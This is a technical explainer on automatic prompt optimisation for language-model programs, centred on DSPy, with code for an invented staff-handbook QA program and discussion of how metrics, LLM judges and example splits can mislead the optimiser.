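# Automatic prompt optimisation for language-model programs, and the risks of optimising against a fixed metric

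## What a language-model program is and what an optimiser changes

A language-model program is software that calls a language model at one or more steps and connects those steps with ordinary code. A program that answers questions about a company's documents might call a model to write a search query, run the search in ordinary code, and then call the model again to write the answer. At each call the model receives a prompt, which contains instructions and the material to work on. Developers usually write these prompts by hand and revise them by trial and error. Automatic prompt optimisation replaces this manual revision with an algorithm, called an optimiser, that tries many versions of the prompts and keeps the one that scores best on a set of examples.

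### Why hand-written prompts are fragile

The wording of a prompt affects accuracy in ways its writer can rarely predict. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, using Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. The instruction "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% accuracy, and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%. Combining the two as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." gave 49.4%.

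The layout of a prompt also affects accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) varied the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points on LLaMA-2-13B. That figure is extreme and the model is old, but *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompt changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

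Researchers disagree about how much of this fragility comes from the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the scoring. Rigid answer matching marks a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it in an unexpected way, so a template that changes the phrasing seems to change the model's ability. They conclude that modern models are more robust than most researchers had believed. If they are right, part of the gain available to an optimiser comes only from phrasing answers the way the scorer accepts, and the optimiser will select for this as readily as for a real improvement.

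A change of model brings its own trouble. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, one stock instruction beat another by 13 points on PaLM 2-L and lost to it by about one point on a second Google model, text-bison (the position of the instruction differed too, so the comparison is loose). Newer studies tested the point directly, by optimising a prompt for one model and running it on others:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped optimised prompts among eleven models on a test of whether one text follows from another. Most swaps did nothing or did harm, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average against each recipient's baseline.
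- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) had better luck. Of 49 transfers between models, 31 raised mean accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. A weaker model's prompt lifted DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%.
- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. They usually still beat the initial prompts, by smaller margins, and in a few cases did worse.
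- *APO-DD* (2026) tuned multi-prompt systems for Qwen3.5-9B, where they improved consistently. On Gemma-4-12B one type of system fell below its starting point in most configurations.

Some of the benefit of tuning often carries over to a new model, but developers can't count on this, so they have to measure again and probably tune again when they change models. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) compare hand-crafting prompts to setting a classifier's weights by hand. The comparison fits best when developers change models, because the hand work has to start over with each new one.

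### The parts of a program

Each step that calls the model is a module. A module has a signature, which is a short declaration of its inputs, outputs and task. Software can build the prompt from this signature. The prompt's instruction tells the model what to do, and its demonstrations are worked examples for the model to imitate. A prompt optimiser changes the instruction and the demonstrations but leaves the code and the model as they were.

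*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a program that answers questions needing facts from more than one document. After a first search, one module reads the question and a summary of the results, then writes a second query. Optimisation started from a one-line seed prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimised instruction fills most of a page. It explains that the first search tends to cover only one of the entities involved and warns against paraphrasing the question. In its worked example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the query should target the region. Each intermediate version the optimiser tried is called a candidate.

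An optimiser chooses among candidates using a metric, a function that scores the program's output. The metric may check for an exact match with a reference answer, run unit tests on generated code, or call a second language model to grade the output (an LLM judge). A rollout is one run of the program on one example, together with its score. The trace of a rollout is the record of every module's inputs and outputs during that run. Rollouts are the main expense, since trying fifty candidates on a hundred examples each takes 5,000 rollouts, and a single rollout may involve several model calls. The model that runs the program is called the task model, and many optimisers also call a proposer model to write new candidates.

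The examples fall into training, validation and test sets. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters split 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between training and validation. They ran the current prompt on the training set and gave its failures to a proposer model, which wrote revised prompts. They used the validation set to choose which revision to keep, and a separate test set only to score the final choice. The final score must come from fresh examples because the prompt was chosen partly because it suited the validation examples, so its score on them overstates how well it works.

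The literature uses these terms more loosely. Some optimisers score candidates on the training set itself, and Agrawal and colleagues divide what they call the training set into one part for feedback and another for selection. How each example was used matters, whatever its set is called.

### The objective and its two gaps

Let $P$ be a program and $p$ its text parameters, meaning the instructions and demonstrations of all its modules. Running the program with those parameters on an input $x$ gives the output $P_p(x)$. The metric $\mu$ scores that output with the help of $m$, the reference answer or other grading material that comes with the example. On a sample of $n$ examples the optimiser searches for the $p$ that maximises the average score:

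$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \hat{M}(p), \qquad \hat{M}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu\big(P_p(x_i),\, m_i\big)$$

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, state the problem in this form. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had set a more ambitious target, and Agrawal and colleagues do the same. They replace the average over a sample with an expectation over the whole population $\mathcal{T}$ of inputs:

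$$M(p) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mu\big(P_p(x),\, m\big)\Big]$$

No optimiser can compute $M$. It has only the sample, and usually a cap on the number of rollouts.

Even $M$ is a stand-in. The developer wants the program to do its real job well on the inputs that it will meet in use. Call that quality $Q(p)$, and suppose that a careful and fully informed assessor could rate it on the metric's scale. The score that the optimiser reports then exceeds the quality that the developer gets by

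$$\hat{M}(\hat{p}) - Q(\hat{p}) = \underbrace{\big[\hat{M}(\hat{p}) - M(\hat{p})\big]}_{\text{sample to population}} + \underbrace{\big[M(\hat{p}) - Q(\hat{p})\big]}_{\text{metric to task}}$$

A prompt can score higher on the sample than it would on the whole population of inputs if it fits peculiarities of the examples. Suppose a program sorts customer messages by urgency, and every delivery complaint among its thirty examples happens to be urgent. An instruction to treat all delivery complaints as urgent will score perfectly on those complaints but wrongly mark many later ones as urgent.

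There is a metric-to-task gap when an output can score well without being good. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in text classification. If the metric is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, the search may find a prompt that makes the model nearly certain of one class whatever the input. That prompt scores very high on every example of that class but does not help the model distinguish between classes. Deng, Wang and colleagues instead scored the difference in probability between the correct label and the most probable incorrect one, with a large multiplier when the model's answer was correct.

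The two gaps need different remedies. More examples narrow the first, and a test set measures it. Neither helps with the second, because a test set scored with a flawed metric repeats the flaw on new inputs. A program can therefore pass a careful held-out test and still be worse at its job than the version it replaced.

### Why ordinary gradient descent does not apply

Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. A prompt can't be adjusted this way because it consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no small steps between one token, such as "solve", and another, such as "explain". Trying every possible prompt is also infeasible, since the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens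 allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token prompts.

Researchers can get around the discreteness of text by tuning "soft prompts", which are sequences of continuous numbers used in place of words. Deng and colleagues point out that people cannot read these prompts and other models cannot use them. Tuning them also requires gradients from inside the model, and many models are available only through a text-in, text-out interface that doesn't provide gradients.

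Programs with several modules are harder still to optimise because their intermediate steps have no labels. Khattab and colleagues assume labels for the final output at most, since labelling the intermediate steps would require new annotation every time the pipeline changed. When a program that searches twice fails, the score alone does not show whether the second query or the final answer was at fault. The hidden layers of a neural network also lack labels, but gradients carry the final error back through each layer. Gradients cannot pass through the text that modules exchange. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call the resulting problem credit assignment, and add that developers generally have few examples and a small budget for model calls. This leaves black-box search, in which the optimiser writes a prompt, runs the program and checks the score.

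The alternative is to leave the prompts alone and change the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt optimiser with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts weights so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. On the open model Qwen3 8B, the prompt optimiser scored 6% higher on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. They were testing their own method in a setting where rollouts were scarce, so the result does not show that changing prompts is more effective in general. On a benchmark of film-review sentiment, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) lists 96.7% for a version of the model RoBERTa with retrained weights, against 91.4% for the same model with the paper's best prompt. Changing weights requires access to them and usually far more rollouts. A prompt works on closed models and is easy to undo. A developer can also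 read it, though the early optimisers produced unintelligible text.

### From token search to whole programs

The first automatic methods were used to test what models knew. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, started from fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "Obama is a _ by profession". They raised accuracy on a benchmark of factual recall from 31.1% to 39.6% by mining and paraphrasing alternatives. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues (2020), swapped tokens one at a time and used gradients to shortlist the replacements, so it worked only on models whose internals were open. RoBERTa scored 91.4% with an AutoPrompt prompt that added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to each film review, and 85.2% with a sensible prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. RLPrompt (May 2022) didn't need the task model's gradients, because it trained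 a small network to generate prompt tokens and rewarded it for high scores. Its prompts were also mostly gibberish, but they kept much of their effect when used on other models.

Later in 2022, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) used a language model to write candidate instructions in plain English and selected the one with the best score. Zhou and colleagues report that it matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks of one benchmark. OPRO (2023) gave the model that wrote new instructions the earlier ones and their scores. It produced the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", with which PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K.

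All of these methods tuned one prompt for one model call. DSPy, released in October 2023, treated the prompts of an entire program as parameters. A developer could compile the program by running an optimiser on it and keeping the tuned version. Khattab and colleagues report that compiling raised GPT-3.5's score on maths word problems from 33% to 82%, starting from a very simple program. DSPy's first optimisers mainly selected demonstrations. MIPRO (2024) searches over instructions and demonstrations together, and GEPA (2025) rewrites instructions using written feedback.

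### The general loop

Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, fit most of this work into a single loop:

1. **Seed.** The developer writes one or more starting prompts, or a model infers them from a few examples.
2. **Evaluate.** The optimiser runs the current candidates and scores them. Some methods also collect written criticism from a model or a person.
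3. **Propose.** The optimiser generates new candidates, by editing words, recombining good prompts or asking a proposer model for a rewrite.
4. **Select.** It keeps the most promising candidates. The simplest rule retains the top few. Others treat selection as a gambling problem and divide a limited number of rollouts between candidates that already look good and candidates with few trials so far.
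5. **Stop.** Most methods run for a fixed number of rounds. Some quit earlier, when several rounds in a row bring no gain.

The experiment with 100 to 300 examples is a small instance of this loop, with a hand-written base prompt and at most three rounds. The survey's formal version uses one evaluation set to guide the proposals, filter the candidates and pick the winner. The loop therefore returns the prompt with the highest $\hat{M}$ it found, and no step measures either gap.

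## Writing and compiling a program in DSPy

An optimiser must be able to find and replace a program's prompts, but developers often embed them in the code as long strings. In September 2023, Khattab and colleagues counted 50 strings of more than 1,000 characters in the code of LangChain, a popular library for building language-model programs, and found that these were generally prompts. In DSPy, their own Python framework, the developer describes each step of the program and leaves most of the prompt's wording to the software.

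### Signatures and modules

A signature can be as short as `question -> answer`. DSPy treats the names before the arrow as inputs and those after it as outputs, and by default it writes the instruction: "Given the fields question, produce the fields answer." The names matter because they appear in the prompt. DSPy's introductory tutorial builds a poem writer from `subject -> haiku`, and renaming the output `limerick` is enough to get a limerick. For anything more complicated, the developer writes the signature as a Python class, which gives each field a type, such as a string or a list. The class's docstring (the text at the top of the class) becomes the instruction.

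Signatures are "declarative" because they specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not how to get a model to produce those outputs. Database queries are also declarative, but a query has an exact meaning, whereas the meaning of `question -> answer` depends on how the model interprets those two words.

A module determines how a program carries out a signature. The basic module, `Predict`, makes a single model call. It holds the signature and a list of demonstrations, which starts empty. `ChainOfThought` adds a reasoning field before the declared outputs and passes the longer signature to `Predict`, so the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. `ReAct` lets the model use tools such as a search function. According to DSPy's *Composing your own module*, it calls `Predict` in a loop to pick the next tool until the model ends the loop or reaches a limit, and then a `ChainOfThought`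 module writes the answer. Because every built-in module calls the model through `Predict`, an optimiser can treat even a complicated program as a list of `Predict` modules to work through.

### An example: questions about a staff handbook

In this invented example, a company wants a program that answers staff questions from its handbook, with one module to write the search query and another to answer the question and quote a supporting passage. The company has 400 questions, each labelled with a correct answer and the handbook passage that supports it.

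```python
class AnswerFromHandbook(dspy.Signature):
    """Answer the question from the passages and quote the one you used."""
    passages: list[str] = dspy.InputField()
    question: str = dspy.InputField()
    answer: str = dspy.OutputField()
    quote: str = dspy.OutputField()

class HandbookQA(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query = dspy.Predict("question -> search_query")
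        self.respond = dspy.ChainOfThought(AnswerFromHandbook)

    def forward(self, question):
        query = self.write_query(question=question).search_query
        passages = search_handbook(query, k=3)
        return self.respond(passages=passages, question=question)
```

The `__init__` method declares the two modules so that DSPy can find them. The `forward` method is plain Python and can contain loops, conditions or calls to other software. Here it calls `search_handbook`, the company's existing search function, which returns three passages. The only prompt text the developer has written is the one-sentence docstring.

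### From signature to prompt

DSPy has a formatting layer, the adapter, between the signature and the model. According to DSPy's *Adapters*, it turns the instruction, fields and demonstrations into messages, and converts the model's reply back into typed Python values. The default adapter separates the fields with markers made of brackets and hash signs. Others use JSON or XML, which suits some models better. Before compiling, the query module's prompt reads roughly as follows, leaving out the markers and the template for the reply:

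```text
Your input fields are:
1. question (str)
Your output fields are:
1. search_query (str)
Your objective is:
    Given the fields question, produce the fields search_query.
```

question: Can I carry unused holiday into next year?
```

Nothing here tells the model that it is searching a staff handbook, or whether the search function works better with keywords or full sentences.

The adapter checks the reply against the declared types. If a signature limits a field to "low" or "high", the adapter can reject "medium". It cannot check meaning, so the `quote` field in the handbook program accepts any string, including a sentence that isn't in the handbook.

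DSPy also caches the model's replies by default and reuses them when a program makes an identical call. This saves money during optimisation, but repeating a call doesn't show how much the model's answers vary unless the developer turns the cache off.

### What compiling does

To compile the program, the developer chooses an optimiser and gives it the program, a metric and some of the labelled questions:

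```python
optimizer = dspy.MIPROv2(metric=handbook_metric, auto="light")
compiled = optimizer.compile(HandbookQA(), trainset=trainset)
compiled.save("handbook_qa.json")
```

While the optimiser runs the program, each handbook question adds two entries to the trace, one for the search query and one for the answer. If the final answer passes the metric, the optimiser can keep both entries as demonstrations. The trace can therefore supply example search queries, even though the company has labelled only answers.

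This treats the query as good because the answer was right, but a poor query can also lead to a right answer. Khattab and colleagues print a prompt that DSPy generated for a program answering questions from Wikipedia. In one of its demonstrations, the question is when the first novel in the *Twilight* series came out. The search query is for the publication date of "the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels" and leaves out the word "Twilight". The program presumably reached the right answer anyway, so the optimiser kept a poor query as a model for later ones.

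MIPROv2 also tunes the instructions. After compiling, the query module's prompt might look like this (also invented):

```text
Your input fields are:
1. question (str)
Your output fields are:
1. search_query (str)
Your objective is:
    Write a search query of three to six words for the staff handbook.
    Use the terms found in its headings, such as "annual leave" for
    holiday and "expenses" for travel costs. Leave out names and dates.
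```

Worked example
    question: My son is ill. Can I stay at home with him tomorrow?
    search_query: emergency leave for dependants

question: Can I carry unused holiday into next year?
```

The field names are the same as before. DSPy's *Signatures in depth* explains that instruction optimisers rewrite the docstring but leave field names and descriptions alone, because other code looks up results by name. The optimiser therefore won't fix a badly named field. The new instruction also contains facts about the handbook that were not in the source code. If the personnel department renames its "annual leave" chapter, the instruction will be wrong even though the code has not changed.

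### Where the comparison with a compiler fails

DSPy's `compile` returns the version of a program with the best average score on some examples, and that version may do worse than the original on particular questions. A conventional compiler must produce machine-runnable code that does what the source specifies. DSPy gives no such guarantee, and nobody could verify its result against the source, because the source fixes only the names and types of the fields and the order of the steps.

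In Khattab and colleagues' experiments, the simplest program for maths word problems was a single `Predict` module with the signature `question -> answer`. After compiling, its demonstrations had a paragraph of working in the `answer` field, with the result at the end. The metric used only the last number in the output, so this passed, and it raised the score because the model now reasoned before answering. This was a real improvement on the benchmark, but a developer whose website displayed the `answer` field would have found paragraphs of arithmetic instead of a number, and the type check would have raised no error.

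### The saved program and a change of model

The `save` call writes each module's instruction and demonstrations to a plain-text JSON file. An optimiser that retrains the model's weights leaves no such readable record of what it changed. The file doesn't contain the Python code, so a developer has to keep the two together, create `HandbookQA()` from the source, and then load the file into it. If someone has replaced the search function since the file was saved, the program will still load as usual, but with prompts tuned for the old function. Demonstrations can also contain personal data. If the question about the sick child came from a real employee, it is now in the file and goes to the model provider with every query.

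When the company changes its task model, it can keep the code, signatures, metric and labelled questions, but the instructions and demonstrations came from a search with the old model. An older description of DSPy presents this dependence on the model as a feature, saying that optimisers compile the same program into different prompts or weights for each model. The company should therefore compile again from the source with the new model, and compare the result with the saved program and the uncompiled one. It should be especially suspicious of demonstrations that the old model wrote, as they may contain mistakes that the metric missed.

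Recompiling a program is usually cheap. According to DSPy's optimiser guide, a typical simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes. Costs range from a few cents to tens of dollars, and are higher for large models and large datasets.

### The current version and its optimisers

Khattab and colleagues released DSPy 3.5.0, the current version, on 10 November 2026, according to pepy.tech's *dspy-ai* page. Many users have older versions. The most downloaded release of the last quarter was 3.1.3, with 18% of downloads, and some users still install versions from the 2.5 series.

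The reference documentation for DSPy lists these main optimisers:

| What the optimiser changes | Optimisers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | LabeledFewShot, BootstrapFewShot, BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch, KNNFewShot |
| Instructions | COPRO, GEPA |
| Instructions and demonstrations | MIPROv2 |
| Model weights | BootstrapFinetune |
| Prompts and weights together | BetterTogether |
| Number of programs run on each input | Ensemble |

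It also lists two more prompt optimisers, SIMBA and InferRules. GEPA joined the framework in version 3.0.0. The optimiser guide suggests BootstrapFewShot for developers with only about ten examples, and MIPROv2 for those who have 200 or more and can run the optimiser for longer. It also reports that a run of MIPROv2 raised a question-answering agent's score from 24% to 51%. The developers call that run informal and don't say which questions the scores came from.

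### What the 2023 experiments found

The 2023 DSPy paper by Khattab and colleagues is still the main published test of the framework as a whole. Its two case studies used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, which are long out of date.

In the GSM8K study they took 200 maths problems for training and 300 for development, and ran their final tests on the benchmark's own test set of about 1,300. They compared several ways of filling the prompt with demonstrations. The simplest drew eight solved problems at random, without any reasoning. Another added reasoning that people had written. DSPy's own method, bootstrapping, ran the program on the training problems, kept the runs that ended in the right answer as demonstrations, and then tried random selections of these to see which scored best on the development set. The main results for GPT-3.5, in per cent, were:

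| Module and demonstrations | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| `Predict`, random examples | 33.1 | not reported |
| `Predict`, bootstrapped twice | 64.7 | 61.7 |
| `ChainOfThought`, no examples | 50.0 | not reported |
| `ChainOfThought`, random examples | 63.0 | not reported |
| `ChainOfThought`, human-written reasoning | 78.6 | 72.4 |
| `ChainOfThought`, bootstrapped | 80.3 | 72.9 |
| `ChainOfThought`, bootstrapped, seven programs voting | 88.3 | 81.6 |

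The paper's headline gain, from 33% to 82%, compares a development score in the top row of this table with a test score in the bottom row, and the two scores come from different programs. On the development set alone, more than half of the rise came from switching from `Predict` to `ChainOfThought` with random examples, a one-word edit to the source that added 30 points. Bootstrapping added 17 and voting added 8.

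On GPT-3.5, bootstrapping also beat human-written reasoning by only half a point on the test set, or six or seven problems out of 1,300. The result is still useful, since nobody had to write the reasoning. On Llama 2 the advantage was larger, at 43.3% against 34.3%, but only on the development set.

Most of the test scores are lower than the development scores, probably because the development problems were easier for this program. Prompts with human-written reasoning, whose examples were drawn at random, dropped by 6.2 points. This is nearly as much as the 7.4-point drop for bootstrapping, where the optimiser chose demonstrations on the development set and could have overfitted to it.

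The other case study used HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The best program wrote a search query, read the results, wrote another query and then answered, much like the handbook program with an extra search. GPT-3.5 answered 31.2% of the test questions exactly right with random examples and 39.6% with bootstrapped demonstrations. Llama 2 went from 31.3% to 36.4%. The headline gains are larger (32% to 46% for GPT-3.5 and 22% to 41% for Llama 2), but they again start from a simpler program and end with several programs combined.

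In a test of `ReAct` with GPT-3.5, the program scored 33.0% on the development set with expert-written examples and 31.0% after one round of bootstrapping. A second round, which started from the compiled program, raised the score to 39.0%. Khattab and colleagues also used compiled Llama 2 programs to train T5-Large, which has only 770 million parameters and then scored 39.3% on the development set.

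The experiments did not control for the number of attempts or model calls. Bootstrapping tried many sets of demonstrations and kept the best, while the random-example baseline was an average over three to five draws. A fairer baseline would have tried as many sets of random examples and kept the best. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model's own reasoning and how much from having more attempts. Voting also multiplied the number of model calls per question, with no matching increase for the baselines.

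The human-written prompts were also a weak baseline. Khattab and colleagues took the human-written reasoning from the GSM8K dataset and adapted the `ReAct` examples from an earlier paper. No prompt writer was given the same 500 problems and an afternoon to work on them. The paper shows that compiling beats a default prompt, often by a lot, but it doesn't compare compiling with a skilled person's best effort. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2024 has a more cautious abstract, without the percentage gains.

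## Writing the metric and dividing the examples

The handbook program compiles against a function called `handbook_metric`, which the company still has to write. The company must also divide its 400 labelled questions according to how the optimiser may use them. Mistakes in either the function or the division will affect the compiled program.

### What DSPy passes to a metric

A DSPy metric is an ordinary Python function. According to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, it receives the labelled example (`gold`), the program's output (`pred`) and sometimes the trace. Some optimisers also pass the name and trace of a single module so the metric can grade that step separately. The function can return true or false, a number, or a number with a written comment. DSPy turns true-or-false results into a percentage and averages the numbers.

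DSPy doesn't check the metric function in advance. If the metric raises an error on an example, DSPy by default gives that example a score of zero and carries on. This keeps one bad example from stopping a long run, but it also makes a bug in the metric look like a bad answer. If the metric calls an LLM judge and the judge's provider times out, a correct answer counts against whichever candidate the optimiser was testing.

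### What each kind of metric misses

Exact match is the simplest metric. DSPy's version first converts both answers to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". It still marks "four weeks" wrong if the reference is "28 days". Removing punctuation can also cause false matches, since "2.5 days" becomes "25 days". Exact match suits short answers with one accepted form, such as a category or a date in a fixed format.

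Token overlap gives partial credit for shared words. A common version, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. A missing "not" barely lowers the score. "Staff may carry over unused leave" scores 0.92 against "Staff may not carry over unused leave", although it means the opposite. DSPy's variant for HotPotQA fixes one case of this by giving zero when one answer is "yes" and the other is "no".

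Developers often add a threshold to turn overlap into a pass or fail, but this can fail correct answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system that had to quote the offending clause. Its metric divided the number of different words shared by the system's quotation and the reference passage by the number that appeared in either, and required a score of at least 0.5. The metric failed quotations that gave only the operative sentence, or joined two parts of a long clause with an ellipsis, although human reviewers accepted them. If the reference passage has 40 different words and the system correctly quotes 15 of them, the score is only 0.375.

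Programmatic checks test a rule directly. DSPy's introductory tutorial has a metric for haiku that gives zero if the poem names its season and one otherwise. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it covers only the rule the developer wrote. An empty string passes, and a spring haiku about a cat that "springs" fails because the code matches those letters anywhere in the text.

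An LLM judge can assess meaning, so it can accept "four weeks" for "28 days". DSPy's `SemanticF1` judge asks a model to estimate how much of the reference the answer covers and how much of the answer the reference supports, then combines the two estimates. Its `CompleteAndGrounded` judge also checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer. If the passages are out of date, a wrong answer can still count as grounded.

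Judges also have consistent biases. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, compared their own prompt optimiser with an older one on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two responses. The older optimiser won 51.5% of comparisons and theirs won 48.6%. After a correction for response length, the older one won 42.6% and theirs won 45.6%, so the judge had apparently been favouring the older optimiser's responses because they were longer.

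Wahi found that a judge can detect a fault but misjudge its importance. One code library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge rated it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as "defensive".

### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, a developer compares its scores with trusted ones and revises its prompt until they agree more often. Wahi did this with a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5, in six rounds on 54 repositories. The last column converts his percentages into counts:

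| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 46.3% | 25 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 44.4% | 24 |
| 3 | Score cap for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 |
| 5 | Score cap for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 28 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and had the judge write its rationale before the score instead of after. The average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points. His explanation is that a model can use its reasons to choose the score if it writes them first, but otherwise produces reasons to justify the score it has already given.

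This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The nine-point gain is measured from the worst round, and the improvement over the baseline is three repositories. Wahi ran each version once, using models from one family. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the results in the table measure one model's agreement with another. Still, the change takes almost no effort and is worth trying. In DSPy, a developer can make it by building the judge with `ChainOfThought`.

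A calibrated judge can also overfit. Wahi tuned a judge prompt to 80% agreement on a small subset, and the same prompt scored 51.9% on the full set. The paper gives the size of the subset as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another. If the subset was the 15 that engineers had scored, agreement may have dropped because the remaining repositories were new to the prompt or because a model had labelled them.

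DSPy's *Metrics* suggests compiling the judge like any other program, with agreement as its metric. For the handbook, staff could mark 100 of the program's answers as right or wrong, tune the judge to agree with half of those marks and check it against the rest.

### A metric for the handbook program

The company wants correct answers of no more than 60 words, each with a real quotation from the handbook. A composite metric can combine these requirements:

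```python
judge = dspy.ChainOfThought(
    "question, reference_answer, proposed_answer -> correct: bool")

def squash(text):
    return " ".join(text.lower().split())

HANDBOOK = squash(open("handbook.txt").read())

def handbook_metric(gold, pred, trace=None, pred_name=None, pred_trace=None):
    correct = judge(question=gold.question,
                    reference_answer=gold.answer,
                    proposed_answer=pred.answer).correct
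    quoted = len(pred.quote.split()) >= 5 and squash(pred.quote) in HANDBOOK
    short = len(pred.answer.split()) <= 60

    if trace is not None and pred_name is None:
        return correct and quoted and short
    return 0.6 * correct + 0.3 * quoted + 0.1 * short
```

The quotation check ignores capitalisation and line breaks and requires at least five words. It is needed because the type check accepts any string as a quotation. It doesn't test whether the quotation supports the answer, so a real sentence from the wrong chapter passes. It also rejects quotations joined with an ellipsis, so the signature's docstring should ask for continuous text. Comparing the quotation with the labelled passage would be stricter, but would fail good answers whenever the handbook states a rule in two places.

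#### Why the metric is stricter for demonstrations

The last three lines of the function give partial credit in ordinary scoring but require a full pass when DSPy supplies a trace, a pattern DSPy's documentation recommends. Partial credit helps the optimiser compare candidates, because a prompt that produces right answers with bad quotations is better than one that gets both wrong. Requiring a full pass keeps right answers with invented quotations out of the demonstrations, where they would be bad examples to imitate.

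A developer can get a similar effect with the `metric_threshold` setting, which is listed in the documentation for DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*. Without one of these safeguards, a half-right run can count as a pass, because Python treats any nonzero number as true.

A metric can also use the trace to check intermediate steps. One of DSPy's sample metrics rejects a run if any search query is longer than 100 characters or nearly repeats an earlier one. The handbook metric could require the search to return the labelled passage. That would exclude right answers reached from a poor query, as in the *Twilight* demonstration.

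The condition `pred_name is None` is needed for GEPA, which passes a trace when it calls the metric for feedback on a single module. According to DSPy's reference page for GEPA, the metric should return the same score whether or not GEPA names a module. A metric that became strict whenever it received a trace would break this rule.

#### How the weights choose the winner

The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are a judgement about what matters to the company. Suppose the optimiser has two candidates. Candidate A answers more questions correctly, but Candidate B quotes the handbook more reliably:

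| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80% | 70% |
| Quotation found | 60% | 95% |
| Within length limit | 90% | 95% |
| Score with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.75 | **0.80** |
| Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | **0.79** | 0.75 |

With the weights in the code, the optimiser picks B, which gets 10 more questions per hundred wrong than A. If the weight on length stays at 0.1, the optimiser picks A once the weight on correctness is above about 0.71. The company should work through such cases before compiling and decide which candidate it would want to use.

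Weights also let one quality make up for another. In the handbook metric, a wrong answer with a real quotation and an acceptable length scores 0.4. DSPy's sample metric for tweets avoids this by assigning zero to any tweet that gives the wrong answer or exceeds 280 characters, however engaging it is. The handbook metric could likewise assign zero to every wrong answer, but then better quotations would not raise the score on questions that the program still answers wrongly.

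### Adding written feedback

GEPA can use a comment returned with the score, which can explain what went wrong when a score such as 0.7 can't. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains that GEPA copies this comment word for word into the prompt for the proposer model. If the metric returns only a number, the prompt contains a stock sentence such as "This trajectory got a score of 0.7."

For the handbook program, a useful comment might be: "The answer is correct, but the quotation is not in the handbook. The relevant passage is under 'Emergency leave'." For the query module, the metric could report that the search missed that passage. DSPy recommends listing which documents a search found and which it missed, and including any error messages from tests.

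A faulty metric will produce faulty comments. Comments can also leak answers into the prompt. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends including reference solutions in the feedback, but warns that early prompts in a run may contain material copied from training examples.

### Whether a more sensitive score gives better prompts

In *Object Aligner*, Drchal (2026) tested whether adding a property of the output that a metric cannot detect to that metric leads to better prompts. He used his own library for comparing structured outputs with a reference.

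One of the properties was order. Suppose the correct order of four items is 1, 2, 4, 3. An answer that swaps two neighbouring items and one that reverses the whole list both get zero under exact match, and both get full marks under a score that ignores order. Drchal's order-sensitive score gives the swap 0.60 and the reversal 0.14.

The other property was whether references between records point to the right ones. In an organisation chart, a mentorship might link person 1 to person 4. The numbers are arbitrary, so a model can number people differently and still produce a correct chart. A score that compares the numbers literally gave such charts 0.74 on average. Drchal's reference-aware score first matches the corresponding people, and gave the same charts 1.

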